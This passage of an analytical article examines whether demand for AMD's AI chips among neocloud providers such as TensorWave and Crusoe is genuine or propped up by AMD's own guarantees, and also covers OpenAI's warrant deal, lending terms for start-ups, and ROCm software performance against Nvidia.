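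Nvidia is an investor in Crusoe too, so AMD was trying to win business from a company that already had close ties to its rival. AMD might have sold Crusoe far fewer chips without offering help of its own. This explains AMD's behaviour well, but it doesn't show that customers will rent the chips, because both chipmakers could be supporting more data centres than the market needs.

The remaining defence is that demand exceeds supply, in which case AMD will rarely have to honour its promises. In July 2026 John Mao of VAST Data, which sells data-storage software, said neoclouds were splitting their orders about evenly between AMD and Nvidia. VAST sells to neoclouds, so Mao has a good view of their plans but also an interest in their growth. Spending on AI chips as a whole can't be evenly split, because Nvidia's profit for the third quarter, about $65 billion, was more than seven times the revenue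 of AMD's whole data-centre business. But neoclouds are only part of Nvidia's market, and orders come before deliveries, so Mao may be right about the companies VAST deals with.

Mao's account also has a more basic weakness as a reply. The question is whether anyone rents the chips after neoclouds buy them, but his account concerns the neoclouds' orders, which AMD's money could be increasing.

AMD's sales figures have a similar problem, because its data-centre revenue includes EPYC, its line of ordinary server processors. That revenue rose 97 per cent in a year to a record $8.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026). Lisa Su said server sales to both cloud companies and other businesses had more than doubled. If so, the rest of the division, including the AI chips, must have grown by less than 97 per cent.

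Rental prices are better evidence, because they depend on people who want to use the chips. DigitalOcean's price rise for the ageing MI300X and Runpod's lack of stock are hard to reconcile with a glut. They aren't proof, because AMD's own purchases of cloud capacity could also leave fewer chips for everyone else, and demand for a few older chips is weak evidence about the much larger orders for new ones.

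### Telling real demand from supported demand

Crusoe's next loan would be a useful test of this view. If a bank lent against AMD chips at close to 6 per cent without a guarantee from AMD, it would be risking its own money on customers renting them. If every such loan still needed a guarantee after several years of rentals, that would strongly support the view that AMD is paying for its own demand.

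The cloud companies could settle much of the question by publishing the share of their revenue that comes from customers who have received no money, shares or guarantees from AMD, excluding AMD's own rentals. TensorWave's contract with OpenAI does not clearly show independent demand, because OpenAI holds AMD warrants. A thousand smaller customers renewing at full price would be more convincing, especially if the company also published how many of its chips were in use.

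AMD could report its cloud commitments separately from its wafer orders, and say how much of the capacity it used, how much it passed on and at what price. If other companies took over the capacity for as much as AMD had agreed to pay, the demand was real and AMD had only committed before they did. AMD would have been substituting for missing customers if it resold the capacity at a loss or left it idle. Payments on the lease guarantees would also suggest a lack of customers, but AMD would make them only after a tenant had run out of money.

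## Who gets the capacity and how well it works

On 16 November 2026, TensorWave announced its largest contract, a six-year deal to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of IT capacity. It will use MI455X chips in Helios racks at several American sites. The first part should open in the first half of 2027 and the last by early 2028. Dina reported that OpenAI will be the only tenant. The companies have not disclosed the price or the locations.

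They have not disclosed the number of chips either. At the ratio of chips to megawatts in Vultr's Ohio plan, 457 megawatts would power about 219,000 chips. The real number is probably lower because the MI455X uses more power than the MI355X. Even half as many chips would be 13 times the number in TensorWave's MI325X cluster.

### A much bigger TensorWave

Nexithon Technologies' *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (2026) put TensorWave's present capacity at 35 megawatts, without explaining where the number came from. SiliconANGLE's *Data center infrastructure startup TensorWave raises $350M* (2026) described three working data centres in June, in Arizona, Florida and Pennsylvania, each with 10,000 chips and about 14 megawatts. A total of 30,000 chips is hard to reconcile with TensorWave's own announcement, where the main achievement was a cluster of 8,192 chips. The 10,000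 chips and 14 megawatts were more likely totals for all three sites.

The law firm Foley & Lardner's *Foley Advises TensorWave in 20 MW Data Center Expansion with TECfusions* described a further 20 megawatts of new space in Pennsylvania and Arizona, which would bring the total to 34 megawatts. So 35 megawatts is plausible if that expansion has opened since June. In that case, the OpenAI contract is for 13 times the capacity TensorWave runs today, or about 33 times if the expansion hasn't opened.

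At the price per chip in Crusoe's plan and 480 chips per megawatt, 457 megawatts of chips would cost about $6.8 billion, nearly 20 times what TensorWave raised in June. Lenders usually cover 70 to 80 per cent of such a purchase, so TensorWave would need between $1.4 billion and $2 billion from investors or from OpenAI in advance. This is a rough estimate, because the MI455X probably costs more per chip but each megawatt would power fewer of them.

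TensorWave also needs data centres, and it has already lost one. In August 2026 it signed a 15-year lease worth about $6.5 billion for a Texas data centre with 222 megawatts of total power, according to Foley & Lardner's *Foley Advises TensorWave in $6.5 Billion AI Data Center Lease* (2026). By November TensorWave and the landlord, Fermi America, had separated, Nexithon Technologies reported. At the same rent per megawatt, space for the OpenAI contract would cost nearly $900 million a year. A 15-year lease would also outlast that contract by nine years, and TensorWave would have to fill the building again with newer chips.

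TensorWave said in June that it had "secured" 2 gigawatts, but SiliconANGLE reported that month that the company had signed leases for 500 megawatts and that Darrick Horton wanted to reach 2 gigawatts within a year. The larger figure probably includes options or preliminary agreements.

### What OpenAI gets from AMD

OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips over several generations. TensorWave's 457 megawatts are about 8 per cent of that, or 46 per cent of the first gigawatt, which OpenAI (2025) planned to start deploying in the second half of 2026. TensorWave will start later, so other suppliers have to deploy chips first. In July 2026 AMD mentioned "multiple deployment partners", but TensorWave is the first the companies have named.

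With the 2025 agreement, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in steps, the first after AMD delivers one gigawatt of chips and the last after purchases reach six gigawatts. AMD's share price also has to hit a series of targets, ending at $600, and OpenAI has to meet technical and commercial conditions. According to AMD, OpenAI had not earned any shares by 27 June 2026.

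Under the terms in AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), chip purchases by either OpenAI or third parties called "Authorized Purchasers" count towards the AMD shares OpenAI can receive. If TensorWave is one of these purchasers, the chips it pays for help OpenAI qualify for the shares. Dina described the contract as part of the AMD partnership, but according to Nexithon Technologies, the companies have not disclosed whether it counts towards the 6 gigawatts.

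The sums are large enough to affect OpenAI's choice of chip. At $600 each, 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion, or $16 billion per gigawatt. The proportional amount for 457 megawatts would be $7.3 billion, about as much as the rough estimate for the chips. OpenAI would get this only if AMD's share price rose far enough, and it may not receive the shares in equal steps. AMD's other shareholders would bear the cost, because 160 million shares are about a tenth of those now outstanding.

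### Start-ups and short contracts

TensorWave also named two smaller customers in June, Fireworks AI and Luma AI, which makes video models. Someone who could never fill an eight-GPU server can still pay Fireworks for a few thousand requests, so the capacity benefits more people than Fireworks' size suggests. TensorWave doesn't say how many chips either company rents.

Start-ups that want their own chips have a harder time. In *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, written for SemiAnalysis, Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026) trace the problem to lenders. A bank that finances a cluster wants to know who will pay for it in year four. A five-year contract with a large company such as Meta is the easiest way to settle this, because Meta pays whether or not it uses the chips. The bank can then judge Meta's finances and mostly ignore the neocloud's. A hundred start-ups on three-month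 contracts might pay more in total, but the bank would have to forecast rental prices several years ahead, which few banks feel able to do.

A neocloud can borrow without such a contract, but at a higher interest rate. In SemiAnalysis's model, raising the rate from 5.62 to 10 per cent cuts the neocloud's pre-tax profit margin from 14.8 to 5.4 per cent. Smaller neoclouds would pay more than 10 per cent, so most of them prefer one big tenant.

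This suits start-ups badly. Many want a large cluster for only a few months, to get a model working before their next funding round, and companies that sell inference often refuse to sign for more than a year because they can't predict their sales. By July 2026, Nishball and colleagues knew of only a few neoclouds still offering one-year contracts, and some of those required full payment in advance. At DigitalOcean's 12-month price, 64 MI300X chips cost about $89,000 a month. At the same price, a cloud that required full prepayment would charge about $1.1 million upfront.

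SemiAnalysis sells price data and advice to lenders, so it has an interest in describing finance as the bottleneck. Its evidence also comes mostly from the Nvidia market. Still, Vultr's 48-month contracts and Hot Aisle's new one-month minimum are consistent with its account.

### Does OpenAI's contract help anyone else?

TensorWave's defenders could reply that a big tenant pays for growth that later benefits small ones. A neocloud that delivers 457 megawatts on time can show lenders a track record, which may let it borrow for a cluster without a famous customer. It also gets better at running Helios racks and can spread its engineering costs over more chips.

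None of the 457 megawatts will serve other customers directly before 2033, when the contract starts to expire. The chips may still be useful then, since the three-year-old MI300X has been getting more expensive to rent, but that is a long time for a start-up to wait. Until then, other customers' capacity depends on how much else TensorWave builds. If it completes only the OpenAI sites, they will share about 35 of its 492 megawatts, or 7 per cent. The 500 megawatts it had leased by June would leave little room for more. If it fills 2 gigawatts and OpenAI takes no more, other customers will have about 1.5 gigawatts, over 40 times what TensorWave runs now.

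Money and staff could run short first. TensorWave employs 225 people and expects to have more than 1,000 by the end of 2027, according to Nexithon Technologies. Until then, its best engineers will put OpenAI's work first, because a late delivery to OpenAI would hurt TensorWave far more than a slow reply to a customer with one server.

A chipmaker's income guarantee to a neocloud may help small customers more than a contract like OpenAI's. Nvidia has started promising neoclouds a minimum income for six years, partly so they can afford to rent out chips for short periods. In an example from Nishball and colleagues, a neocloud charges $6.75 per GPU-hour in the first year and Nvidia guarantees $3.68. Nvidia takes 40 per cent of the difference, or $1.23, and the neocloud keeps $5.52. If the neocloud loses its customers, Nvidia rents the chips at the guaranteed price, which covers the loan but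 leaves the neocloud almost no profit.

AMD's reported promise to Crusoe rests on the same idea, and Crusoe does rent out AMD chips by the hour. This complicates the argument about circular finance, because a guarantee can inflate AMD's sales and also allow a start-up to rent a server for a month. A five-year contract with a large company, signed without a guarantee from AMD, would be better evidence of demand but would not help the start-up.

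### Speed and cost in use

Customers who find AMD chips to rent still have to make their software run well on them. Horton told an interviewer in 2026 that ROCm was now "pretty much plug-and-play". SiliconANGLE reported his comment alongside other companies' complaints that ROCm was buggier and harder to use than CUDA.

In December 2024 SemiAnalysis published the results of five months spent testing AMD's MI300X against Nvidia's H100 and H200. Its engineers hit so many faults that they couldn't train models properly with AMD's standard software and had to rely on special versions from AMD's staff. The Nvidia chips worked from the start. At the time, TensorWave was giving AMD's engineers free use of chips it had bought from AMD so that they could fix the software.

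AMD's chips did better at inference. SemiAnalysis's tests of May 2025 found that companies that owned their chips could generate text more cheaply on AMD's than on Nvidia's for some models. But customers who rented for less than six months always got better value from Nvidia. More than a hundred neoclouds competed to rent out Nvidia's chips and only a handful offered AMD's, so AMD's rents stayed high enough to cancel the advantage. AMD's chips now cost less per hour than their rough Nvidia equivalents at DigitalOcean, Crusoe and Vultr, so Nvidia may no longer be the better value everywhere. In Spheron's fine-tuning test, though, the finished job cost less on Nvidia's H100.

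SemiAnalysis tested newer chips in February 2026 with InferenceX, a benchmark that measures how much text each chip produces at a given response speed, and at what cost. Companies that serve very large models combine several techniques: they process prompts and generate answers on separate groups of chips, spread the parts of the model across many servers, and use four-bit arithmetic. AMD's MI355X could compete with Nvidia's B200 when using some of these techniques separately, but it fell behind when using them together. AMD revises ROCm often, so the gap may have narrowed since. The result suggests that AMD's chips suit a customer with a medium-sized model on one server better than a company running a huge model across dozens.

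Helios is AMD's attempt to win the second kind of customer. AMD advertises 15 per cent more peak speed in four-bit arithmetic than Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that also links 72 GPUs, and up to 30 per cent more tokens per dollar. Nexithon Technologies pointed out that AMD based these comparisons on Nvidia's published specifications. Peak speed is what a chip could do if it never had to wait, and how close it gets depends on the software. If Helios reached 60 per cent of its peak in real work and Nvidia's rack reached 75 per cent, Helios would be 8 per cent slower.

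### Large clusters

Training a model on many servers is a harder test of a GPU cloud than running a model. After each step, the chips have to combine their results through a communication library, software that controls what each chip sends, to which chip and when. AMD adapted its library, RCCL, from Nvidia's. If one connection stalls, the other chips wait, and the customer still pays for all of them. An hour's wait on 1,024 MI300X chips costs almost $2,000 at DigitalOcean's 12-month price.

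In 2025, the AI company Zyphra trained a model called ZAYA1 on a cluster of that size, using 1,024 MI300X chips on IBM's cloud. ZAYA1 has 8.3 billion parameters and uses about 760 million of them for each token. Zyphra reported results comparable with those of well-known models of similar or larger size. Because the run used IBM's cloud, it is little evidence about TensorWave, Vultr or Crusoe in particular, but it shows that a customer can rent AMD chips and train a competitive model on them from scratch.

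Zyphra had help that most customers won't get, though. AMD and IBM designed the cluster with it, and Zyphra's engineers wrote some of the routines for AMD's chips by hand. The model is also small by the standards of the leading laboratories, and the cluster had an eighth as many chips as TensorWave's.

How well a cluster works also depends on the company that runs it. SemiAnalysis's ClusterMAX ranking grades GPU clouds on ten criteria, including reliability, networking and pricing. In November 2025, before investing in Crusoe, SemiAnalysis gave it gold, the second-highest grade. That grade may not reflect the quality of Crusoe's AMD service, because Crusoe also rents out Nvidia chips, and a cloud can run one make of chip much better than the other.

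OpenAI may help smaller customers more through software than through spare capacity. It created Triton, a language in which programmers can write a GPU routine once and run it on both AMD's and Nvidia's chips. AMD said in July 2026 that the two companies' work on Triton and ROCm was improving the tools for other developers, and that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, was helping to write GPU code. The claim is promotional but believable, because a fault that OpenAI's engineers fix in a shared library is also fixed for someone renting a single MI300X, provided that the fix works on the older chip. If coding agents can easily rewrite routines that engineers once tuned by hand for Nvidia, customers will lose one of their best reasons for staying with CUDA.
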